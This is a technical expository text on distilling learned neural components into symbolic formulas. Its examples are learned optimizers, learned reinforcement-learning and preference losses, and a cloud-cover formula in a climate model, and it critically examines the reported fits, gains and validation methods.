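Zheng and colleagues tested the search on rules they already knew. They used gradients from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, and again gave the search the last 20 steps. The hardest rule was Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so that parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds.

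| True rule | Recovered formula | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $-0.01g_t$ | $-0.01g_t$ | 1.00 |
| Weights falling evenly from 1 to 0 over ten steps | Similar weights, without the smallest | 0.94 |
| A made-up rule, $e^{g_{t-4}} + g_t^2 + 2g_{t-2} + g_{t-1}$ | Almost the same square, $1 + g_{t-4}$ in place of the exponential, and the other two terms inside a tanh with a stray $g_{t-9}$ | 0.98 |
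| Momentum, keeping 0.6 | Weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12 on the five latest gradients, plus 0.05 times the asinh of the sum of the two before them | 0.97 |
| Adam | Weighted sum of gradients and asinh terms, divided by the root of a weighted sum of squares | 0.89 |

Zheng and colleagues write that the search "faithfully" reproduces the known equations. That is true for gradient descent and a fair description for momentum. The correct momentum weights are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.05, and asinh is nearly linear for small inputs, so the last term adds little error. But the formula only lists the weights, so the reader has to notice that each is about 0.6 times the one before.

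For the made-up rule in the third row, the search replaced $e^{g}$ with $1 + g$, which is accurate only for small gradients. At $g = 0.1$ these are 1.105 and 1.1, but at $g = 2$ they are 7.4 and 3. Readers can't detect this error from an $R^2$ of 0.98.

"Faithfully" is the wrong word for the Adam result, because the formula contains asinh terms that Adam lacks, although its overall shape, a weighted sum over a square root, is right. Zheng and colleagues call these terms noisy and don't print their constants. On two smaller tasks, the fit to Adam was far worse, with $R^2$ values of 0.25 and 0.31, while the fit to momentum still reached 0.83 and 0.85.

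The inputs are probably part of the problem. Adam's formula is short if the two running averages are available as columns, but this search had to build both from raw gradients, one term per step. So a learned optimizer with a simple rule may still be hard to fit if the table lacks the right columns.

### What six formulas lost

Zheng and colleagues distilled six recurrent teachers. Two received raw gradients. The other four received gradients and running averages normalized as in Adam, and one of these four also received a third such input with adjustable exponents. The losses below were measured on a deeper classifier, using teachers trained on one digit classifier and formulas distilled from those teachers. The other two columns show measures that Zheng and colleagues introduced for comparing optimizers.

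| Teacher | Look-back, per input (steps) | Complexity | Teacher's loss | Formula's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 25.2 | 182.9 | 0.23 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.26 |
| Raw gradients, improved meta-training | 27.4 | 220.6 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Two Adam-style inputs | 5.3, 2.4 | 104.7 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| Two inputs, improved meta-training | 5.7, 3.1 | 121.4 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
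| Two inputs, smaller network | 5.5, 2.2 | 80.3 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Three inputs, smaller network | 4.6, 2.0, 4.1 | 67.0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

Every formula had a higher loss than its teacher, by 43% and 74% for the two raw-gradient teachers and by 9% to 17% for the other four. In each row the difference is smaller than the teacher's own spread, so no single row is convincing, but the loss was higher in all six.

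The formulas also matched Adam-style teachers more closely than raw-gradient ones. On two small tasks, formulas for the first raw-gradient teacher had an $R^2$ of 0.46 and 0.54, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for the two Adam-style teachers tested. The printed example comes from a raw-gradient teacher, the kind that the search fits worst. Formulas that explain only about half the variation can still train a network, probably because any rule that points roughly downhill reduces the loss.

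A weak fit also makes the details of a formula less reliable. When Zheng and colleagues removed the hyperbolic functions from the search for one raw-gradient teacher, $R^2$ fell only from 0.54 to 0.53. That difference is almost no reason to prefer the formula with those functions.

### How far back and how complex

The look-back measure, which Zheng and colleagues call the temporal perception field, is the average age of the gradients that a formula uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

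$$\text{look-back} = \frac{\sum_i i\,|c_i|}{\sum_i |c_i|}$$

If the current gradient has a weight of 3, the previous one 2, and the one before that 1, the look-back is $(0 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/6 = 0.67$ steps. Momentum that keeps 0.9 of its old average has a look-back of 9. The other measure, mapping complexity, is the size of the smallest formula that matches the teacher to within a chosen error.

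Zheng and colleagues suggest that optimizers that look further back converge faster. They base this on two pairs of teachers in which improved meta-training raised the look-back and lowered the loss. But complexity also rose in both pairs, so the better training may have caused all three changes. The look-back of 25.2 is puzzling, because an average over a 20-step window can't exceed 19. They must have used a longer window here or calculated the measure differently.

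A larger problem, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that both measures ignore computation already done in the inputs. Adam has a look-back of zero and a complexity of 1 if its normalized running average is supplied as an input. For momentum built from raw gradients, Zheng and colleagues estimate complexity as half the square of the number of steps it takes for a gradient's weight to fall to 5%. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, this takes 28 steps, so the complexity is about 400. That is higher than for any of the six learned optimizers, even though the rule takes one line when a running average is supplied. The Adam-style teachers therefore look simple partly because some of the computation is already done in their inputs.

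The complexity measure had one practical use. The two-input teacher scored lower on it than the raw-gradient teachers, which suggested that its network was larger than necessary. Zheng and colleagues cut the network from two layers to one, and its loss fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

### Retuning for a larger network

For larger tasks they used the three-input teacher and summarized its formulas in one general form:

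$$\Delta x_t = -\sum_{z}\sum_{\tau} W_{z,\tau}\;\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{z_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $z$ stands for each of the three inputs in turn, $\tau$ counts steps back, and $W$ contains a weight for every input at every step, or about 60 weights for a 20-step window. The constant $\gamma$ limits large values. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an input of 0.01 stays at 0.01, while an input of 1 becomes 0.1. This simplified formula had an $R^2$ of 0.88 against the teacher.

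The formula reduces to Adam's update when $\gamma$ is very large and only the current normalized average has a nonzero weight. The distilled rule therefore generalizes Adam, with a longer memory and softer limits.

Zheng and colleagues then meta-trained the formula itself on ResNet-50, adjusting $W$ and $\gamma$ instead of imitating the teacher. This took less than 20 hours and 30 GB of graphics memory. The retuned formula trained ResNet-50 to 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best of 12 listed settings of gradient descent. The difference is nine images in a test set of 10,000, and Zheng and colleagues give no spread for either figure.

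They also tested the formulas before retuning, which makes it possible to separate the two stages:

| Task used to meta-train the teacher | Three inputs, before → after | Raw gradients, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical test function | 91.3% → 95.4% | 13.4% → 10.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8% → 95.3% | 70.0% → 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small classifier | 94.4% → 95.5% | 83.2% → 84.5% |

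Distillation alone produced usable optimizers, but they could not compete with well-tuned gradient descent. Before retuning, one of the three-input formulas beat none of the 12 gradient-descent settings, another beat four, and the third beat seven. The narrow lead came entirely from retuning, which adjusted dozens of constants on the same task used for the test.

The form of the formula still mattered, since retuning barely helped the formulas from the raw-gradient teacher. That teacher also produced a different form for each task. In one, the step grew roughly with the square root of the gradient. Another added to the step when the last two gradients had the same sign, and the third resembled Adam. The three-input teacher produced the same form every time. It's hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the teacher and how much from its Adam-style inputs. A fair test would apply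 the same retuning to a hand-written weighted sum of those inputs.

Accuracy also depended on the formula's complexity. A formula of complexity 10 reached 93.5%, only 1.9 points below the one of complexity 100. At complexity 200, accuracy fell to 12.0%, close to guessing among ten classes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On CIFAR-100, the formula trained a larger network, ResNet-152, to 78.07% accuracy, while gradient descent with a gradually decreasing step size reached 80.26%. With MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the formula did better, at 75.22% to 74.90%. Without further tuning, it also beat AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, on six language tasks with the model BERT. But AdamW used a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the highest value that BERT's developers recommend, which made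 it easy to beat.

### Searching without a teacher

Recent direct searches have reported larger gains. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) built candidate rules from the ingredients of standard optimizers, such as gradients, running averages and step sizes. The depth they allowed gives about $1.7 \times 10^{65}$ possible rules. The program scores a rule by training a small network with it for ten passes through the data and measuring the remaining error.

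The search covered ten target formulas with three networks each. In 25 of the 30 cases, it found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. Four of the five failures involved the largest network, which is discouraging for using such rules at scale.

The median reduction in error across the 25 successes is about 30%, smaller than the total reduction of 44.47% that Finkelstein and Brum report. Their figure matches the reduction in the summed raw errors, where one physics formula with errors in the hundreds of millions outweighs everything else.

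The standard optimizers could probably have done better, too. In 18 of the 30 cases, the best one used the largest learning rate or stabilizing constant tested, so larger values might have improved it. The search also keeps the best of many rules, and some will have scored well only because of a favourable random start. Finkelstein and Brum leave tests with multiple random seeds, larger networks and longer training to future work.

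Zheng and colleagues needed a teacher, but they could then retune the formula distilled from it on a network with millions of parameters. Finkelstein and Brum's search was feasible only because each trial was tiny. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, have since applied direct search to transformer pretraining. Their language-model agents write optimizers in a small programming language, and a compiler rejects invalid programs before any training. Short trials can favour fragile rules, so long runs determine the final winner.

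The winning optimizer outperformed Muon, a strong hand-written optimizer, in its developers' own tests and used about as much memory. It trains only the weight matrices, and AdamW trains the other parameters. One of its steps rescales whole rows of a matrix, which a formula applied to each parameter separately, like Zheng and colleagues', can't do.

### Larger learned optimizers

Nobody seems to have published a symbolic distillation of a learned optimizer on the scale of VeLO. VeLO's design makes this difficult because the function to be distilled changes from array to array and from step to step. Like the optimizer of Metz and colleagues, VeLO runs a recurrent network on each array of parameters. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), this network also generates the weights of the smaller network that updates the individual parameters. *Celo* (2025) adds that VeLO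 combines several small networks from a stored bank.

Large learned optimizers can also do things that no formula based only on gradients could reproduce. Metz and colleagues tested theirs on

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y)^2$$

which is lowest wherever $x = y$. Adam goes to the nearest such point and stops. The learned optimizer also moves towards the line but drifts along it to $(0, 0)$, as if large parameters carried a penalty. The gradient is zero everywhere on the line, so a formula with a window of past gradients would soon stop moving. To copy the drift, it would need the parameter's value as an input.

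The closest later success involves a different kind of optimizer, an evolution strategy, which tries random variations and moves towards the better ones without using gradients. In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Lange (2022) meta-trained a network to guide an evolution strategy, then worked out an explicit rule from the network. The rule remained highly competitive.

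Celo2 looks like the best current candidate for distillation. Its network is small, and the running averages it relies on are available as inputs. Moudgil and colleagues also found that Celo2 works better when the network determines only the direction of the update, while a fixed calculation sets its size. A formula would therefore only need to match the network's output up to a constant factor.

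But in one comparison, a one-line rule already takes the network's place. Muon takes a running average of the gradients and adjusts it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction of the weight matrix. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in applying this adjustment to the network's output instead of the running average. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon. A distilled formula would have to be extremely accurate to preserve any of the network's advantage over the running average on that task.

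## A learned loss function rewritten in two lines

Zheng and colleagues used a search program to distill their optimizers, and it returned long formulas. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) distilled a learned loss function by hand. They plotted what the network computed, decided which features of the plot mattered, and wrote a two-line formula with those features. The formula trained agents about as well as the network did.

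### Evolving the network

Like PPO, the learned loss, LPO, depends on the policy ratio $r$ (an action's new probability divided by its old one) and the advantage $A$, which is positive for good actions and negative for bad ones. Lu and colleagues normalize the advantages in each batch, so an advantage of 1 is one standard deviation above the batch's average.

Training tries to maximize the average of

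$$rA - f(r, A)$$

The first term grows when good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. Large changes make training unstable, so $f$ penalizes them. In the theory behind these algorithms, this penalty is called the drift function. In PPO, the penalty is zero while $r$ stays within $\epsilon$ of 1. If a good action's ratio rises above that range, or a bad action's falls below it, the penalty grows just fast enough to cancel any further increase in the first term. The objective is then flat, so there is no gradient to push the ratio further.

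LPO uses a network for $f$. In the original version, the network passes eight combinations of $r$ and $A$, such as $(1-r)^2A$ and $\log r$, through 128 hidden units, for a total of 1,152 weights. Lu and colleagues also added PPO's penalty to the network's output, so the search began near PPO. If PPO's penalty had been the best possible, the network could have learned to output zero.

They trained the network with an evolution strategy. Each variation of the weights was scored by how much reward a new agent earned by the end of training with those weights. With 32 variations in each of 672 generations, this took about 21,500 complete training runs, all on one task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Because Brax is a fast physics simulator, the process took only two days on four graphics processors.

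### Reading the loss from a picture

The penalty depends on only two quantities, so Lu and colleagues could show the whole function in one heat map, with the ratio on one axis and the advantage on the other. The colour showed the slope of the whole objective as the ratio increases, because training follows the slope, not the objective's value. Training makes the action more likely where the slope is positive and less likely where it is negative.

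They compared this map with PPO's and found two important differences. One concerns bad actions that have already become much less likely, roughly those with a ratio below $1 - \epsilon$. PPO's slope is zero there, but LPO's is positive, so training raises the action's probability again. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a term from earlier work on PPO. Rollback keeps the agent trying, at a moderate rate, actions that currently look bad.

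The other difference, called cautious optimism, concerns good actions that have become more likely. PPO stops rewarding the change once the ratio passes $1 + \epsilon$. LPO keeps rewarding it, but less and less, and eventually stops for the most extreme advantages, which may only be estimation errors.

Both features should spread the policy's probability over more actions. Lu and colleagues checked this on Ant by measuring entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Over ten runs, entropy stayed significantly higher with LPO than with PPO. This effect came from LPO's penalty alone, without the separate entropy bonus that researchers often add to the objective.

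Networks evolved on other Brax tasks had generally similar maps, so the features are unlikely to be specific to Ant. The maps also consistently contained spikes, abrupt changes in slope near $r = 1$, where a good action had become less likely or a bad one more likely. Adding the spikes to the formula didn't improve performance, so Lu and colleagues left them out and suggested that they were mostly artefacts of the network's design. This result is a good reason to omit the spikes from a replacement, but it is weaker evidence that they do nothing in LPO, since the network might depend on them in a way the formula doesn't.

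### The formula

Lu and colleagues named the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its penalty is

$$f(r, A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \text{ReLU}\big(\log(r)A - 0.6\tanh(\log(r)A/0.6)\big) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Each line takes a quantity and subtracts a copy of it flattened by $\tanh$. For small changes the two nearly cancel, because $\tanh x$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small. For larger changes the copy levels off and the penalty grows. If a good action becomes less likely or a bad one more likely, the expression inside the ReLU is negative and the penalty is zero, as in PPO.

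Suppose a good action with $A = 1$ has become 50% more likely. Then $(r-1)A = 0.5$, and the penalty is $0.5 - 2\tanh(0.25) = 0.5 - 0.490 = 0.010$. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$. Now suppose a bad action with $A = -1$ has become half as likely. Then $\log(r)A = 0.693$, and the penalty is $0.693 - 0.6\tanh(1.155) = 0.693 - 0.492 = 0.20$, while PPO again gives 0.3. The slopes below are those of the whole objective, $rA - f$:

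| | PPO penalty | DPO penalty | PPO slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action, $r = 1.5$, $A = 1$ | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0 | +0.94 |
| Bad action, $r = 0.5$, $A = -1$ | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.34 |

For the good action, the slope would be 1 without a penalty, so DPO barely slows the change, while PPO has stopped it. For the bad action, the slope would be −1 without a penalty. DPO makes it positive, so training pushes the ratio back up from 0.5, an effect called rollback.

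The ratio at which rollback begins depends on the advantage. For $A = -1$, the slope changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56, and for $A = -2$ at about 0.70, so the formula stops an action's probability from falling sooner when the advantage is more negative. Lu and colleagues describe LPO's rollback as starting at roughly $1 - \epsilon$, which is 0.8 if $\epsilon = 0.2$. The formula has the same kind of rollback, but it begins at a different ratio.

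A similar calculation shows the caution for good actions. At a ratio of 1.5, the slope is 0.94 for an advantage of 1 and 1.8 for an advantage of 3, so the better action is reinforced more strongly. At a ratio of 3, the slopes are 0.42 and 0.03, so the better action is barely reinforced. LPO's slopes cross over the same way, and Lu and colleagues point out that the formula reproduces this.

The researchers judged the match between formula and network by comparing heat maps, and they give no figure for fidelity. They also don't explain how they chose the constants 2 and 0.6, beyond calling them appropriate. In the optimizer work, by contrast, the search optimized for fidelity. Unlike a search that minimizes average error, a person can ignore parts of the teacher's output that look unimportant, but the result then depends on that person's judgement.

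### How well it works

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and DPO on a range of Brax tasks, with ten random seeds each. DPO matched LPO, and both beat PPO on most tasks, with less variation between runs. Ant was the only one of these tasks used to develop the network. The comparison used the settings, such as the length of training, that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO on each task, so it did not favour the new losses.

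They also ran all three on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, again with ten seeds and settings tuned for PPO. These games are very different from a walking robot, so they are a harder test of whether the loss works out of distribution. Lu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that they evolved LPO inside Brax's own version of PPO. The network may have adapted to details of that code, and a formula copied from it could have the same problem.

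Lu and colleagues also prove that DPO's penalty meets the theory's three conditions, which LPO's network had to be designed to meet. The ReLU keeps the penalty non-negative. When $r = 1$, both $r - 1$ and $\log r$ are zero, and $\tanh 0 = 0$, so the penalty is zero as well. For the condition on the slope, the slopes of the two expressions inside the ReLU are

$$A - \frac{A}{\cosh^2\!\big((r-1)A/2\big)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{A}{r} - \frac{A}{r\cosh^2\!\big(\log(r)A/0.6\big)}$$

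Since $\cosh 0 = 1$, both are zero at $r = 1$. The ReLU multiplies the slope by 0 or 1, which leaves it at zero.

The theory then guarantees that no update makes the policy worse and that the policy converges to the best possible one, provided each update finds the exact maximum of the objective. Real training takes a few gradient steps on a sample of experience, so the guarantee applies only to idealized versions of DPO and PPO.

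### Why this case was easy

The main advantage was that the network had few inputs, so its behaviour could be plotted in a way that the 39-input optimizer's could not. Lu and colleagues considered giving the network more information, such as the progress of training, but decided against it partly because the result would have been harder to analyse. This choice before training allowed a short formula afterwards, as did the choice to keep messages small in the physics networks.

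Starting near PPO also helped. Lu and colleagues evolved another version, LPO-Zero, without PPO's penalty built in. After two days of evolution on 350 of Google's TPU chips, it still performed well below LPO. It had learned to stop rewarding changes beyond a certain ratio, as PPO does, but only for bad actions. LPO-Zero also had a different network and trained on several tasks, so the gap may not come only from the starting point. Even so, a network that starts near a known rule is easier to interpret, because people only have to describe how it differs from that rule.

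The three conditions narrowed the possibilities further by fixing the penalty's value and slope at $r = 1$. Lu and colleagues also left out the spikes, so they had to describe only how the penalty rises in two corners of the map.

Goldie and colleagues, who call this a manual distillation, have since used PySR to distil LPO automatically. They also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write penalties directly, starting from PPO and seeing only how well each attempt performed. Its best penalty for Ant, here with $\epsilon = 0.2$, was

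$$|A|\,(|\log r| - \epsilon)^2$$

when a good action's $\log r$ rises above $\epsilon$ or a bad action's falls below $-\epsilon$, and zero otherwise. At the two points in the table above, this gives slopes of +0.73 and +0.97, so it continues to reward good actions and rolls back bad ones, as DPO does. The model may have known about DPO from its training data, so this isn't independent evidence for the two features. Its best penalty for the MinAtar games never penalizes changes to bad actions at all, so it has no rollback.

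Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They evolved LPO again on a different task, a simplified Space Invaders, and let the network take into account how much of the training was over. Early in training, it rolled back bad actions and continued to reward good ones, much like the original LPO. By the end, it instead rolled back good actions that had become too likely and let bad actions become rarer without limit.

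This version outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of tasks, although the tests used only three seeds. DPO's formula therefore describes a good penalty for cases where the penalty must stay the same throughout training. A formula for the newer network would need time as a third variable. Jackson and colleagues drew separate heat maps for the beginning, middle and end of training, and described the change in words instead of writing a formula.

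### Learned losses for classifiers

In supervised learning, researchers have also found that learned losses resemble known ones. The clearest example, described in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022), was a formula from the start, so there was no teacher network to distil. Its effect still wasn't obvious from the formula. When the model is almost always right, the loss stops raising the probability of the correct class and begins to lower it.

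This seems perverse, but a common technique called label smoothing has a similar effect. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a higher probability for the correct class, which can make a classifier overconfident. Label smoothing changes the target for each class $k$ from $y_k$ to

$$y_k(1 - \psi) + \frac{\psi}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\psi$ sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and $\psi = 0.1$, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.91, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to 0.01. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 is then overconfident, and training lowers it.

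The single-term loss $|\log(1.1p)|$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, can do nearly the same thing. It falls to zero at $p = 0.909$ and rises to 0.095 at $p = 1$, so training settles near $p = 0.91$ here too.

The 2022 paper shows the resemblance by working out how one training step changes the model's outputs under each loss, then comparing the results as the training error approaches zero. The researchers already had a formula, so they needed only the last step of distillation, which is finding out what the formula does. Some losses found by two earlier meta-learning methods, GLO and TaylorGLO, behave the same way.

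The learned loss also takes less computation than label smoothing, because it computes a term only for the correct class rather than for every class. In the thesis *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, Raymond (2024) used patterns found in learned losses to design sparse label smoothing regularization by hand. This loss is faster than ordinary label smoothing and uses less memory. Raymond also plots neural-network losses that change during training and compares their effects with those of learning-rate schedules and early stopping.

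### Learned losses for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. The loss should make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) built such losses from small networks and evolved them on a problem that took less compute. In that problem, a robot that could already walk was trained on pairs of recorded runs to avoid using one leg.

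When they fixed the outermost function of the loss and evolved the rest, the networks turned into known formulas. One type of search always produced a variation of an existing loss called CPO, which is approximately

$$\alpha \log \pi_w + \lambda \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_w - \beta \log \pi_l\big)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants. Training maximizes this expression. The other type of search led to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that shares its initials with Lu and colleagues' algorithm but is unrelated to it. Alfano and colleagues had built logarithms into the networks to let them reproduce known losses, which makes these results less surprising.

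When Alfano and colleagues evolved the outermost function as well, the losses no longer matched any known formula and worked much better on the robot. With 30% of the preferences deliberately reversed, the robot scored 3,417 with the best learned loss and no more than 2,049 with any existing one. They plotted the slopes of the losses, as Lu and colleagues had done. Standard losses push the preferred and rejected answers apart less strongly once the preferred one is more likely, but the learned losses continued to push them apart.

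They then wrote a new loss by hand. It first trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, then gradually switches to SimPO, an existing loss that keeps pushing the model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones for longer. They tested it on three combinations of language model and dataset, and another model compared the answers with GPT-4's. The best version of the hand-written loss won 35%, 39% and 42% of the comparisons, and the best existing method for each combination won 33%, 38% and 33%. After a correction for answer length, the new loss led on two of the three. The learned losses without a known formula did poorly on language models, possibly because they had adapted too closely to the robot task.

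So an idea taken from the networks transferred to language models, although the networks themselves didn't. But when Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules for the switch, the schedules' ranking on the language models was the exact reverse of their ranking on the robot. Most of the new loss comes from existing methods, so it isn't a close copy of any network.

A more recent learned loss has remained a network. When developers train a language model with rewards, they usually penalize it for moving away from a reference model, and they measure the distance by a standard formula, the KL divergence. Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, replaced this formula with one based on a small network of 380 parameters. They also tried a simple hand-written penalty, half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities. These are the accuracies on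 school mathematics problems, with two training algorithms:

| Algorithm | KL | Squared differences | Network, random start | Network, evolved start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 81.2% | 86.7% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| GSPO | 80.7% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

The hand-written penalty performed better with one algorithm, and the networks performed better with the other. Yuan and colleagues gave the networks' penalty a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the KL penalty, so some of the gain over KL may come from a weaker penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

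This network would be easy to distil because it computes a function of a single probability, which anyone could plot as a curve. But evolving the starting weights took 180 training runs and improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points over random weights. A formula for the evolved network would therefore reveal little about what makes a penalty work.

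## Putting the formula back and measuring what is lost

Lu and colleagues tested their two-line penalty by training agents with it, and it worked. Any other distilled formula needs the same kind of test, because its error on a table of inputs and outputs does not reliably predict how the whole system will perform.

### From the table to the running system

The first step is to replace the network component with the formula. SymTorch, the library by Tan and colleagues, removes the component completely. Gradients can still flow through the formula to the rest of the model during training.

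The next step is to refit the constants. The search found values that match the teacher, but other values may make the system work better. Zheng and colleagues' optimizer, for example, performed as well as gradient descent only after retuning. Because the formula's form stays fixed, usually only a few numbers need adjusting.

The other parts of the system may also need to adapt, since they learned to work with the teacher. Tan and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They turned the three numbers that describe each state into ten observations. Their model compresses the ten observations back into three numbers with a linear layer, uses a small network to predict how fast those three change, and converts the answer back into ten. They replaced the small network with three formulas, then trained the linear layer for another 200 passes through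 the data with the formulas fixed.

| | Error on a later stretch of the training trajectory | Error on 200 new trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.2 | Highest |
| Formulas | 15.7 | Much lower |
| Formulas after fine-tuning | 12.7 | Much lower |

Fine-tuning recovered 40% of the accuracy lost in the swap on the training trajectory. On new trajectories, the formulas did better than the network even without fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to the single trajectory it was trained on. Testing only on that trajectory would have shown only the loss in accuracy, so it's important to test on new tasks as well as familiar ones. However, the result comes from a single trained network.

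A test also needs controls, such as deleting the component, as Hayes and colleagues did with attention heads. If the researchers retuned the formula, they should give the old hand-written rule the same tuning. A second network distilled from the same teacher helps separate the effect of distillation from the effect of using a formula.

### Small errors in a loop

All three versions of the Lorenz model had an $R^2$ above 0.998 on the familiar trajectory, but even errors this small can add up over many steps. Let $e_t$ be the gap at step $t$ between the system's state with the formula and its state with the teacher. If the formula errs by $\delta$ at every step, then roughly

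$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

At each step, the system multiplies the existing gap by $a$. Without new errors, the gap shrinks if $a$ is below 1 and grows if $a$ is above 1. With the same one-step error of $\delta = 0.0001$ in each case, the gap after 1,000 steps is 0.001 if $a = 0.9$, 0.1 if $a = 1$, and 210 if $a = 1.01$. (In practice, the last gap would stop growing once it was as large as the system's normal range.) The value of $a$ can't be calculated from the table used for the search, because it depends on the system around the formula.

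The direction of the errors matters too. If they are equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and with $a = 1$ the typical gap after 1,000 steps is about 0.003, instead of 0.1 when they all have the same sign. A search that minimizes squared error scores both cases equally.

Chaotic systems amplify small differences between a formula and the component it replaces. These differences often matter less when training a model, because a parameter that has moved too far usually gets a gradient that pushes it back. This may be another reason why Zheng and colleagues' formulas could train classifiers despite having an $R^2$ of only about 0.5.

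A large gap also means that the formula receives inputs unlike any in the table. Its error on those inputs can be much larger than $\delta$, and a formula with a division or an exponential may return infinity or no valid number.

### A cloud formula in a climate model

Climate modellers often face this problem, because a component that fits its training data well may do badly when run inside the model. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 50 to 100 km wide. These are too large to show individual clouds, so the model needs a rule for estimating how much of each cell is cloudy.

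Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a better rule in simulations with cells 2.5 km wide, which they averaged onto an 80 km grid. They had no teacher, since PySR fitted the simulation data directly, but they did use networks to choose the inputs. From 24 candidates, they repeatedly added the one that most improved a network's accuracy. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change of humidity with height. The resulting formula has the form

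$$f = I_1(H, T) + I_2(\partial_z H) - \frac{1}{q_c/a_8 + q_i/a_9 + \epsilon}$$

$I_1$ is a polynomial in humidity $H$ and temperature $T$, and $I_2$ is a polynomial in the change of humidity with height. The last term depends on cloud water $q_c$ and cloud ice $q_i$. The result is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

When humidity and temperature are average and humidity doesn't change with height, $I_1$ is 0.44 and $I_2$ is zero. Without water or ice, the last term is −0.94, so the sum is negative and the formula predicts a clear sky. With 20 milligrams of cloud water per kilogram of air, the last term is −0.05, and the formula predicts that clouds cover 39% of the cell.

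The formula had an $R^2$ of 0.940, compared with 0.962 for a network with the same five inputs. Even a network with four inputs did slightly better than the formula, at 0.944.

The formula was easier to repair, however. Cloud cover should never fall as humidity rises. Grundner and colleagues set the formula's derivative to zero and found that it broke this rule in some dry air, about 1% of the samples. They fixed this by setting a temperature-dependent minimum for humidity, with no loss of accuracy. One of their networks broke the same rule at humidities above 95%, and they saw no similarly easy fix.

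They then tried the formula and the networks on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. Amounts of cloud water and ice are different there, and at first every scheme had an $R^2$ below 0.15. The table shows the squared errors after refitting, in squared percentage points of cloud cover:

| Data used for refitting | Formula | Network with the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One column of air at one moment | 148 | 200 |
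| 100 columns at all available times | 62 | 29 |

The formula did better with very little data, probably because it has only 11 constants. With plenty of data, the network's flexibility became an advantage.

Two years later, in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) replaced the existing cloud scheme in the atmospheric part of the ICON climate model with the formula. With the formula's original constants, the model produced far too much cloud, and its radiation differed significantly from observations.

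They then adjusted 24 constants together, 10 in the formula and 14 elsewhere in the model, such as those for convection. An automatic search compared each simulation's global averages with observations and tried new settings. Since errors in fast processes such as cloud formation show up quickly, the search began with two-day simulations and moved on to runs of a week, a month and a year. It needed 830 simulations, but only 28 covered a full year.

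Grundner and colleagues also tuned the old scheme in the same way, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the tuning. These are the errors in the map of average cloud cover over 20 simulated years:

| Cloud scheme | Error |
|---|---|
| Old scheme, tuned by hand | 12.64% |
| Old scheme, tuned automatically | 11.66% |
| Formula, tuned automatically | 9.87% |

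About a third of the total improvement came from better tuning. The rest came from the formula, though it may have helped that the formula has ten adjustable constants and the old scheme has four. The largest gains were over the Southern Ocean, where the error fell by 76%. The error in reflected sunlight hardly changed.

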